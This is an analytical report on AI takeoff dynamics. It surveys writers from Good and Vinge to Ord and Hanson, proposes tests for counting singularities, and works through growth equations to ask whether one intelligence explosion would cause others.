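# Would one intelligence explosion set off others? Single jumps and chains in AI takeoff

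## What an intelligence explosion is, and the claim that others would follow

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and most writing about it describes a single event in which progress speeds up enormously, machines far surpass human ability, and life afterwards bears little resemblance to life before. A further claim is that the first explosion would set off other upheavals of the same kind, each sooner and more disruptive than the last.

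People often call such an upheaval a singularity, a word with several meanings. Here it means a break after which growth or change no longer follows the earlier trend. In mathematics, it can also mean a point at which a curve rises to infinity, though "vertical asymptote" is a clearer name for that.

### Good's argument

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to 1951, when the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and finds a first version of the explosion argument in a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. The classic statement came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

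1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers in their turn, and the step repeats.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

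Good left the repetition implicit, but the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument starts with a machine more intelligent than any human and therefore better than any human at designing machines. It can design something more intelligent than humans could have designed. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the next machine.

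Chalmers also separated what the argument proves from what it assumes. He used "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, but the claim that anyone will ever build AI+ needs separate arguments. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems and that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

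Even if all this is granted, the argument shows only that each machine can be better than the one before, not how much better or how long each redesign will take. If the first redesign adds one unit of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the machines will keep improving forever but never gain more than two units in total. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly and that the redesigns not take too long.

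Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that casts more doubt on his predicted date than on his reasoning.

### Vinge's limit to prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into this discussion. The mathematician John von Neumann had used it earlier in conversation, but apparently to describe ordinary technological progress. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, linked it to machines more intelligent than humans, which he expected between 2005 and 2030.

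Vinge concluded from Good's runaway process that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is a point at which "our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that do this far faster still would create a future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals, and people have no experience from which to forecast it. Vinge thought science fiction writers had felt the effect first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine.

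In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people constantly confuse Good's idea with Vinge's. He treated them as separate schools of thought, alongside a third that expects smooth, accelerating technological change. Good's claim is about the feedback from intelligence to the design of intelligence, while Vinge's is about what people can foresee. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of Vinge's claim with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since you would have to play chess as well as it did to know where it would move. Either claim could be true without the other, because a feedback loop could accelerate along a predictable curve, and a mind could be impossible to predict without any runaway feedback.

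Vinge's limit is a problem for anyone who forecasts a series of explosions, because the second and third would come after the first, when by his account the models no longer work. He did make one forecast about that period himself, writing that he saw no reason why the new, faster progress would not produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". That is probably the nearest thing to a chain in the founding texts, but he described it as part of one event, "the Singularity", rather than as a second one.

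### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

The process behind an intelligence explosion is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Ord (2026) uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It applies whether humans still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new successor. It also covers loops whose gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion.

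The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a simple formula to describe what decides between a fizzle and an explosion, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduces. The rate of change in a system's intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). When AI does the designing, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort. If the effort doubles while the difficulty stays the same, progress goes twice as fast. If the difficulty doubles too, the speed doesn't change.

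Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers disagree about what makes a takeoff fast or slow. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* gives the two best-known definitions. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

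Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, closer to the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years. He means a *smooth* takeoff, with warning signs along the way. The blog post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the label because a smooth takeoff might well come sooner in calendar time than a sudden one. Neither label implies a particular cause. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, points out that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" even though he predicts a slow takeoff, and that a sudden takeoff could happen without recursive self-improvement if ordinary human research produced a big enough leap.

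### Four shapes of growth

The word "explosive" covers several kinds of curve that behave very differently. The four quantities in the table all start at 2 and reach 4 after one year.

| Year | Linear: adds 2 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Super-exponential: squares every year | Towards a vertical asymptote: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
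| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.75 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | no finite value |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 | – |

These kinds of growth differ in how the yearly percentage increase changes. With linear growth it falls, from 100 percent in the first year to 50 in the second and 33 in the third. With exponential growth it stays at 100 percent. With super-exponential growth it keeps rising, here from 100 percent to 300 and then 1,500, though the quantity in this example is still finite at every date. The last column shows a more extreme kind of super-exponential growth, in which the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on. Those intervals add up to two years, so the quantity passes every finite level before year 2.

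In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the mechanism in the last column. If AI systems design computer chips, a doubling of chip speed makes the designers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or cleverer without becoming faster.

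Nobody has to believe that anything will actually become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. The curve may fit well for a time and then fail as the process nears a limit. Researchers in other fields also disagree about what a vertical asymptote in the data would mean. According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), some writers who find one in the long-run record of evolution and history conclude that the growth cannot last. Others, especially in "Big History", which treats cosmic, biological and human history as one story, see it as a sign of coming transitions.

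The last column shows a single explosion, but it is easy to mistake for a chain of them because it contains infinitely many doublings, each taking less time than the one before, and the later ones add far more than the early ones. One rule generates the whole column, and growth never departs from the earlier trend, so shrinking intervals are not enough to make a second singularity.

### The claim in three parts

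The claim that one explosion would set off others consists of three smaller claims:

1. A first intelligence explosion happens.
2. It causes further breaks in the trend.
3. Those breaks come faster than the first and disrupt more.

A *follow-on singularity* is another break of the same kind as the first. The first causes it, and the gap between the two is much shorter than the gap between the first and its own predecessor. A *chain* is a first singularity followed by several follow-on singularities.

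Even a first intelligence explosion might not happen. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably would not ignite one, though he stressed the "probably". Vinge also thought that engineers might be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design, in which case hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never start.

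Even if an intelligence explosion does start, it might be the only one. AI could improve very quickly for a few years, then reach a limit and stay there, having transformed the world once. Or progress could settle into a new steady pace, much faster than the old one, with no further jumps.

Further breaks could also follow without coming at shorter intervals. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops, through AI software, chip technology and chip production, and predicts that AI will automate software first and chip production last. Software has the shortest delays, since each cycle requires training a new model, and chip production has the longest, since it requires building factories. If each loop caused its own break, the later breaks would depend on slower processes. The first explosion might speed up construction, so the later breaks would not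 necessarily take longer to arrive, but the order of the delays shows that the claim that breaks would accelerate needs an argument.

A second break that comes sooner is also not necessarily more disruptive. It might follow within months and matter little to a society the first had already upended, or take fifty years and matter more than anything before it.

The full claim therefore requires much more to be true than any one of its parts does. If someone gave the first part a 50% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if both are true, they would give the full claim a one in eight chance.

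### The last invention, or the first of several breaks

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this condition, but many others leave it out. Vinge did not believe the machine would meet it. He thought such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

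The phrase concerns what people need to do, and machines would continue inventing. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His account therefore allows for any number of later inventions, but he gives no reason to expect them to arrive as separate breaks. As he describes it, people hand over the work of invention once, and all later inventions are part of the same explosion.

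In the other picture, the first ultraintelligent machine starts a series: its arrival breaks the old trend, something it makes possible breaks the new one, and so on. This picture tends to appeal to people who already see the past as a series of breaks and machine intelligence as the next. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) listed several questions that writers on the subject had left unsettled, including whether the technological singularity is unique or "have there been others". He also reported the view of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts that superintelligence may come but sees no reason to rank it above earlier leaps in the complexity of the universe. Chaisson's view counts against the singularity being unique, but it doesn't explain how one leap would cause the next, as a chain requires.

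The vocabulary is confusing because a "chain" can also mean a series of improvements within one explosion. Yudkowsky used it this way when he compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Good's succession of machines and Vinge's ever more intelligent entities also belong to a single explosion, and none of the three writers was describing a series of explosions.

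Hardly anyone defends the full claim. Its parts appear separately in the theory of self-improving AI, Forethought's work on feedback loops, the economist Robin Hanson's history of "growth modes" (eras such as farming and industry, each with a roughly constant economic doubling time), models of evolution and history in which crises come at shrinking intervals, and studies of the many upheavals that a single acceleration could bring, such as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

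## What would count as a second singularity

Whether one singularity could set off another depends partly on what counts as a singularity. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, replied that the term "has a precise meaning" and that today's systems don't fit it. Their definition requires machines to surpass human intelligence and improve themselves repeatedly, but a finished model stays the same however much people use it. Altman seems to have meant something milder. A year earlier, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he had described progress as "one smooth curve" that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

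So Riemer and Peter were denying a claim that Altman may not have made. Their definition also excludes AI helping people build its successor, which already happens and which Ord counts as recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had begun to think about "the next thing" after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but that need not be another singularity.

### Nine meanings of the word

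The word "singularity" has never had one precise meaning. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature and noted that many writers combine several. The first two columns of the table follow his list, and the third gives what each meaning implies for a second singularity.

| Meaning | What the singularity is | Could there be a second? |
|---|---|---|
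| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | It is a trend, so there is nothing to count |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | It is a process, so there is nothing to count |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems produce still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop | Yes, if one stops and another starts |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds far beyond human ones appear | No, they can appear for the first time only once |
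| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | Yes, for anyone who gets past the first |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Yes |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity ends in a crisis, and different dynamics follow | Yes |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | Yes, if a new growth curve begins |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress goes to infinity in a finite time | Not in the same quantity |

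Sandberg found that few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. He also found that people disagree about whether a singularity happens to one system or to the whole economy, and about whether what matters is the event, the process behind it, or its uniqueness in history. If a singularity is unique by definition, there cannot be a second one, regardless of the evidence.

### Four tests

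To count singularities, people need a test that they can apply to actual events. Four tests cover most of what writers have in mind.

Under the growth-rate test, a singularity is a lasting switch to a much faster rate of growth. Robin Hanson uses this test in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He says most innovations, even famous ones such as fire, writing, computers and plastics, did not change the growth rate of the economic era in which they appeared. Farming and industry were exceptions, so he expects the next singularity to be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". The higher count includes two much more speculative eras, one of growth in animal brains and one of growth in the universe itself. If the lower count is right, the second singularity was the Industrial Revolution.

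The asymptote test is far stricter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) defines a singularity as an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. He thinks the laws of physics probably forbid one, but he would accept converting the whole planet into the best possible computers as a reasonable approximation. He says that if engineering difficulties stopped the process well before that, the result might be only a "phase transition" of Hanson's kind.

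Several researchers found that the history of world population fitted a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Population has not fitted the curve since 1970, but Sandberg argues that such models can still be useful, because a curve heading for infinity shows that some other process must take over before it gets there.

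The horizon test comes from Vinge, who wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) collects comments on the idea from eight writers, including Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg. In *Singularity* (1998), a reply to a discussion of his essay, Vinge made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This claim is easier to believe, but it makes singularities harder to count, because progress could become a little less understandable every year without a singularity happening in any particular year.

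Finally, the jump test is for a discontinuity, a sudden advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts has searched the history of technology for such jumps. Applying the test to AI requires a trend to compare new models with, which the Epoch Capabilities Index could provide. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, describes the index as a score based on more than 40 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability. If a model released in 2027 had the score that forecasters expected for 2032, it would be five years ahead of the trend, though the number of years that counts as a discontinuity is a matter of choice.

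### The same events, counted four ways

The Industrial Revolution is a real case for these tests. Three imaginary cases start with AI capability doubling every year on some agreed measure.

- *A model far above trend.* One model arrives five years early, 32 times as capable as the model before it. The yearly doublings then resume from the new level.
- *A plateau between two surges.* Capability doubles ten times a year for two years and then stops rising for five. After that it doubles twenty times in a single year.
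- *A staircase.* Every month brings a model about 6 percent better than the last, which adds up to one doubling a year.

| Case | Growth-rate test | Asymptote test | Horizon test | Jump test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1 | 0 | 1, or 0 if superhuman minds are essential | 0 in yearly figures, 1 on a scale of millennia |
| Model far above trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plateau between two surges | 2 if "lasting" means many doublings, 0 if it means many years | 0 | 1 from beforehand, up to 2 for people living through it | 1 or 2, depending on the trend used for comparison |
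| Staircase | 0 | 0 | 0 for the next step, perhaps 1 for the distant top | 0 from afar, one per step from close up |

The Industrial Revolution was sudden by the standards of the farming era, when the economy took about 900 years to double. The change took only a few centuries, though nobody living through it saw world output leap from one year to the next. Whether economic history contains a break also depends on the curve used to describe it. A series of steady growth modes has a break wherever one mode gives way to the next, while a single hyperbola accelerates smoothly throughout. Sandberg reports that Hanson tried both on estimates of past world output and that the hyperbola fitted worse.

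People who use the horizon test also disagree about the Industrial Revolution. Hanson says that today's economy would bewilder a Roman merchant as much as Rome's would have bewildered a caveman, which suggests that history already contains at least two horizons. Vinge would count neither as a singularity, because he regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of a singularity.

The model far above trend is a singularity only by the jump test. It might be the most impressive machine anyone had seen, but progress continues at its old pace afterwards. It wouldn't be a prediction horizon either, since the forecasters had expected a model like it to arrive, but five years later than it did.

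The plateau between two surges causes the most trouble for the jump test, because the test needs an "earlier rate" and there are three to choose from. The first surge lasts only two years, but its twenty doublings are more than Hanson finds in the hunting, farming or industrial era, none of which has had more than ten. At the original trend of one doubling a year, the progress made in the final surge's single year would have taken twenty years. At the first surge's rate of ten doublings a year, it would have taken only two. Nothing improved during the plateau, so by that rate any advance at all is worth infinitely many years. The case is plausible, because Forethought describes how AI's improvement of its own software might prove too weak to cause an explosion, and how one might still follow once AI was improving chip technology as well.

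Whether a staircase of progress looks stepped or smooth depends on how often an observer checks it. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker playing back its signal. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length, too short for most people to notice. Steps in AI development can last months. An observer who checks every day sees no progress for weeks and then a jump, while one who checks once a decade sees a smooth exponential curve. Over ten years, the staircase makes AI about a thousand times as capable without ever departing from its trend, so an enormous change can happen without a singularity.

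### Singularities made by the measure

A curve can also shoot up to infinity merely because of the units used. Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates, whereas the one at the centre remains in any coordinates. Ord borrows their terms for AI, calling a singularity a *coordinate singularity* if it disappears when the measure changes and an *essential singularity* if it does not.

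His example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 90 percent of its tasks right and improves by two percentage points a year. If *r* is the share of tasks it gets right, it attempts 1/(1 − *r*) tasks for each failure. That is 10 tasks at the start, then 12.5, 17, 25 and 50 in the next four years. In the fifth year reliability reaches 100 percent and the number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, even though reliability has risen in a straight line.

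Hutter had used the same formula for chess. In this example, perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and chess programs approach it at a steady pace. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, it goes to infinity as the programs approach perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 higher than another is only a tiny bit more intelligent.

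The research organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a human would need. This "time horizon" has been growing at least exponentially. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the benchmark's kind of task, at any length, with perfect reliability. It might still lack other abilities, such as creativity or learning on the job.

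Some of the tests depend more than others on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress can therefore look steady or explosive, which is a problem for the growth-rate test. The test for vertical asymptotes is less sensitive to scale, because if a quantity grows beyond every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Reliability and the mean time between failures are not similar, because the time between failures can grow without limit but reliability can never exceed 100 percent. A jump measured in years also stays the same when the scale changes. If a model has the score that forecasters expected five years later, it is five years ahead whether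 they plot the score or its logarithm.

A poor choice of measure could even produce a false chain. Suppose AI systems reach perfect scores on a coding benchmark, then on a mathematics benchmark a year later, and then on a law benchmark six months after that. A graph of the mean time between failures would show three vertical asymptotes at shrinking intervals, but only because the systems had reached the maximum score on three tests. A second singularity should therefore show up in several measures, including some without a maximum score, such as economic output or the pace of discovery. This also partly answers an objection from Riemer and Peter, who argue that humans and machines are not climbing a "single ladder" of intelligence. They may be right, but a break in the growth of output would be visible even if intelligence has no single scale.

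### Whether anyone inside would notice

People could agree on the measure and still disagree about what happened, because they experience time differently. Hutter imagines a virtual world inhabited by software minds, which he calls "insiders", while "outsiders" are ordinary humans watching from the real world. If faster computers ran the whole virtual world at twice the speed, every thought would take half as long, but so would everything the insiders might time it against, so they would notice nothing. If they could see the real world, it would appear to slow down. If the speed-up followed a hyperbola, the insiders would live through an infinite future in a finite time outside, and the outside universe would seem to them to come to a halt.

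The outsiders would see the virtual society speed up until they couldn't follow it. For a while they could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Eventually they might see only noise, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

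A perfectly even speed-up of minds and their surroundings would be a real change, since clocks and electricity meters in the real world would register it, but it is an extreme case. If only the minds became faster, their surroundings would seem to slow down. To an AI researcher thinking ten times as fast, every experiment would seem to take ten times as long. Most AI systems that matter to the economy depend on laboratories, factories and people, which would not speed up with them, so these systems would have plenty of signs that their own speed had changed.

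Whether each singularity would come sooner than the last depends on whose time is measured. In Solomonoff's model of AI systems that design faster computers, each doubling of speed takes half as much calendar time as the one before, but the same amount of time as experienced by the AI systems doing the work. A series of singularities could likewise accelerate for outsiders while arriving at regular intervals for those systems. Anyone who claims that the intervals shrink therefore has to say which measure they mean. Calendar time is the natural choice, since the claim is usually about what would happen to human society.

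### Following, causing and sharing a cause

Suppose that two breaks pass every test. There are still three ways in which they could be related.

1. B came after A.
2. A caused B.
3. A and B had one cause.

Two jumps form a chain only if the first sets off the second. Hanson's history of economic eras shows that industry came after farming, but he says nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. Industry needed farming, since hunter-gatherers could not have fed factory towns, but that doesn't mean farming set it off. People farmed for thousands of years before industry appeared, so farming alone can't explain why industry arrived when it did.

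Two speedups in growth that share a cause are easy to mistake for a chain, in which the first causes the second. Suppose steadily cheaper computing power makes it possible to automate software research in 2030 and factory work in 2035, and growth speeds up both times. If the factory robots would have been ready in 2035 even without the automated researchers, the first speedup did not cause the second. If the automated researchers designed the robots, and human engineers would have needed until 2060 to do so, then the first speedup did cause the second.

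Because nobody can rerun history without the first break, people can only judge its effect on the later one by tracing what the later break depended on, then asking whether the first break supplied it and how long it would otherwise have taken.

A chain needs both breaks in the trend and a causal link between them. In Ord's microphone example, each increase in volume causes the next, but none of them breaks the trend. Hanson's eras show clear breaks, but without an established causal link between them.

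### The definition from here on

The growth-rate test is the closest fit for a chain of singularities, because it distinguishes a new era from a single remarkable machine and allows for more than one such era. In the rest of this report, a break from the earlier trend counts as a singularity only if it appears in more than one measure. A sudden advance followed by a return to the old rate of progress counts only as a discontinuity.

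The first singularity causes a second if, without the first, the second would have come much later or not at all, and if something the first produced explains the second's timing. The gaps between singularities have to shrink in calendar time. If the first is an intelligence explosion in the next few decades and its predecessor was the Industrial Revolution, the gap before it is between two and three centuries. A second singularity 20 years after the explosion would easily come soon enough to qualify, but one 200 years after it would not.

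## What one self-improvement loop can produce

A second intelligence explosion would have to start where the first one ended, so how the first ends matters as much as how it begins. A loop in which AI improves AI can fizzle out, grow steadily or accelerate. Economists and computer scientists distinguish these cases with one short equation.

### The growth equation

Let *A* be the capability of an AI system on some agreed scale. In the standard model, *A* rises at the rate

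*dA/dt* = *kAʳ*

where *k* sets the overall speed and *r* measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further improvement. If *A* doubles, improvement becomes 2ʳ times as fast.

The value of *r* determines whether successive doublings take more time, less time or the same time. Going from 2 to 4 takes twice as much improvement as going from 1 to 2, but the improvement happens 2ʳ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ times as long as the one before. If *r* is 0, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the growth curve has a vertical asymptote.

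In the table, *A* starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 a year.

| *r* | Kind of growth | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | None |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | None |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | None |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 1.37 | 1.94 | 1.998 | At 2 years |
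| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | At 1 year |

When *r* is below zero, growth is slower than linear, because each gain slows the next. When *r* is above 1, most of the growth comes at the end. With *r* = 2, *A* takes almost eleven months to reach 10, then passes every higher number in the next five weeks.

An exponent *r* even slightly above 1 produces an asymptote. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that an exponent of (*n* + 1)/*n* puts the asymptote at time *n*, so with *r* = 1.01 it is a hundred years away.

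Ord explains that economists derive a value of *r* from ordinary research by starting with a theory Charles Jones published in 1995. In this theory, two effects slow research. Doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as much progress because they duplicate some of each other's work, and ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If *L* is the number of researchers, progress is proportional to *Lˢ* × *A¹⁻ᵈ*, where *s* is at most 1 and *d* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

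When AI does the research, the workforce *L* is the available computing power multiplied by *A*, the efficiency with which software turns computing power into research. If computing power stays fixed, the two powers of *A* combine into a single power, *r* = 1 + *s* − *d*. With invented values of 0.7 for *s* and 0.5 for *d*, *r* is 1.2. So if *s* is greater than *d*, growth still heads for an asymptote even as ideas get harder to find.

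Ord points out that this models an explosion in labour, since more efficient software increases the number of AI researchers without making them cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Measurements of *r* are rough too, and small errors matter because values of 0.95 and 1.05 imply very different futures.

Some economists have ruled out every value except exactly 1. According to Sandberg, they argue that a higher value would make knowledge infinite at some future date and a lower one would mean it started from zero at some past date. Sandberg objects that a growth model doesn't have to hold for all time.

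Moravec (1999) had found the same threshold a few years earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, which models how knowledge and computers improve each other. Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do. If computers add the knowledge themselves, their speed becomes infinite in a finite time in this model.

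He then decided that this assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker ones. Growth was only exponential when computing power rose in direct proportion to knowledge, but it had an asymptote again when computing power rose with the square of knowledge. Computing power would rise that way if the number of computers and the power of each one both grew in proportion to what people and machines knew.

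The solution in that case is the tangent function, which has infinitely many vertical asymptotes at equal intervals. Mathematically, a single loop then produces a series of singularities, but only the first can be meaningful, because knowledge would have to start again from minus infinity after each one.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If *A* grows at a rate proportional to a power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, where *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of a power. If *A* grows at the rate *A* log *A* instead, its percentage growth rate rises forever, but *A* is finite at every date.

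This is because each doubling of *A* adds the same amount to log *A*, so the percentage growth rate rises in equal steps. The doublings take roughly a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on. These intervals shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. A thousand doublings take about seven and a half years, and a million take about fourteen. If *A* grows at the rate *A* (log *A*)², the intervals are roughly one year, a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, and all the doublings together take less than 20 months.

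Growth at the rate *A* log *A* is doubly exponential, which means that the number of digits in *A* grows exponentially. Ord thinks it could arise if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. He later discovered that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred this form for the same reason: Kurzweil couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

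This kind of growth is unusual among smooth curves, since a slight change to the equation removes it. It becomes far more likely once the model includes the time that improvements take.

### The time each loop takes

Developers have to design, train and test a new AI model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one cycle of a feedback loop its *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, to months for a better training process, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology.

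If every loop takes the same time, a vertical asymptote is impossible, because only a finite number of loops fit in any finite time and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each loop takes a month and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The smooth version of the same rule, with *r* = 2, reaches infinity at the end of the first month, when the stepped version has only reached 2.

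Generation times therefore have to shrink. Ord's "Singularity Theorem" states exactly what an asymptote needs:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total.
- *A* must eventually pass every level if the loops go on for ever.

The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and they can't take *A* to infinity. If *A* never passes some level, it stays finite however many loops run. If the generation times have a finite total and *A* eventually passes every level, infinitely many loops finish by a definite date, and *A* passes every level before then.

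The size of each improvement hardly affects whether *A* has a vertical asymptote. In one of two imaginary loops that Ord compares, the *n*th trip round the loop takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2ᴬ. If *A* starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after four trips, or about two years and a month. Yet it never has an asymptote, because the time per trip shrinks slightly too slowly.

In the other loop, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. If *A* also starts at 1, it takes about 4,550 trips and nearly nine years to reach 10. But the trip times have a finite sum, so *A* reaches infinity after about a century.

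The process without an asymptote would be far more alarming to live through than the other, at least for the first hundred years. Ord doesn't treat the difficulty of reaching an asymptote as a reason to relax. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Early data also can't show whether there is an asymptote. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but there would be no asymptote if that pattern continued indefinitely. Whether one exists depends on growth at every level of capability, and faster growth at some levels can make up for slower growth at others.

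### A speed limit on Solomonoff's explosion

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents the best-known model with shrinking generation times. Money buys artificial computer scientists at the current price of computing, and human and artificial computer scientists both bring that price down. The price halves every four years when only humans are working on it, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

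Solomonoff calculated how long it would take for the workforce to become infinite. The answer was less than five years if a year's spending at the starting price bought as much research capacity as the whole human profession had. Smaller budgets only delayed it, to about 11 years with a tenth of the money and about 21 years with a hundredth.

Ord's retelling uses simpler numbers. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The doublings add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

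Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make a new chip. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so computing speed rises 32-fold in 46.5 months. The next doubling would have taken three weeks, but it now takes a month, as does every later one. After four years, computing speed has reached 64 times its starting level instead of infinity.

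By the end of the fifth year, speed has doubled 18 times and is about 260,000 times its starting level. But its growth rate has stopped rising, so speed now grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity either. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, though he thought growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely. His main worry was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Computing had become cheaper only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that technologies not yet discovered would continue the trend.

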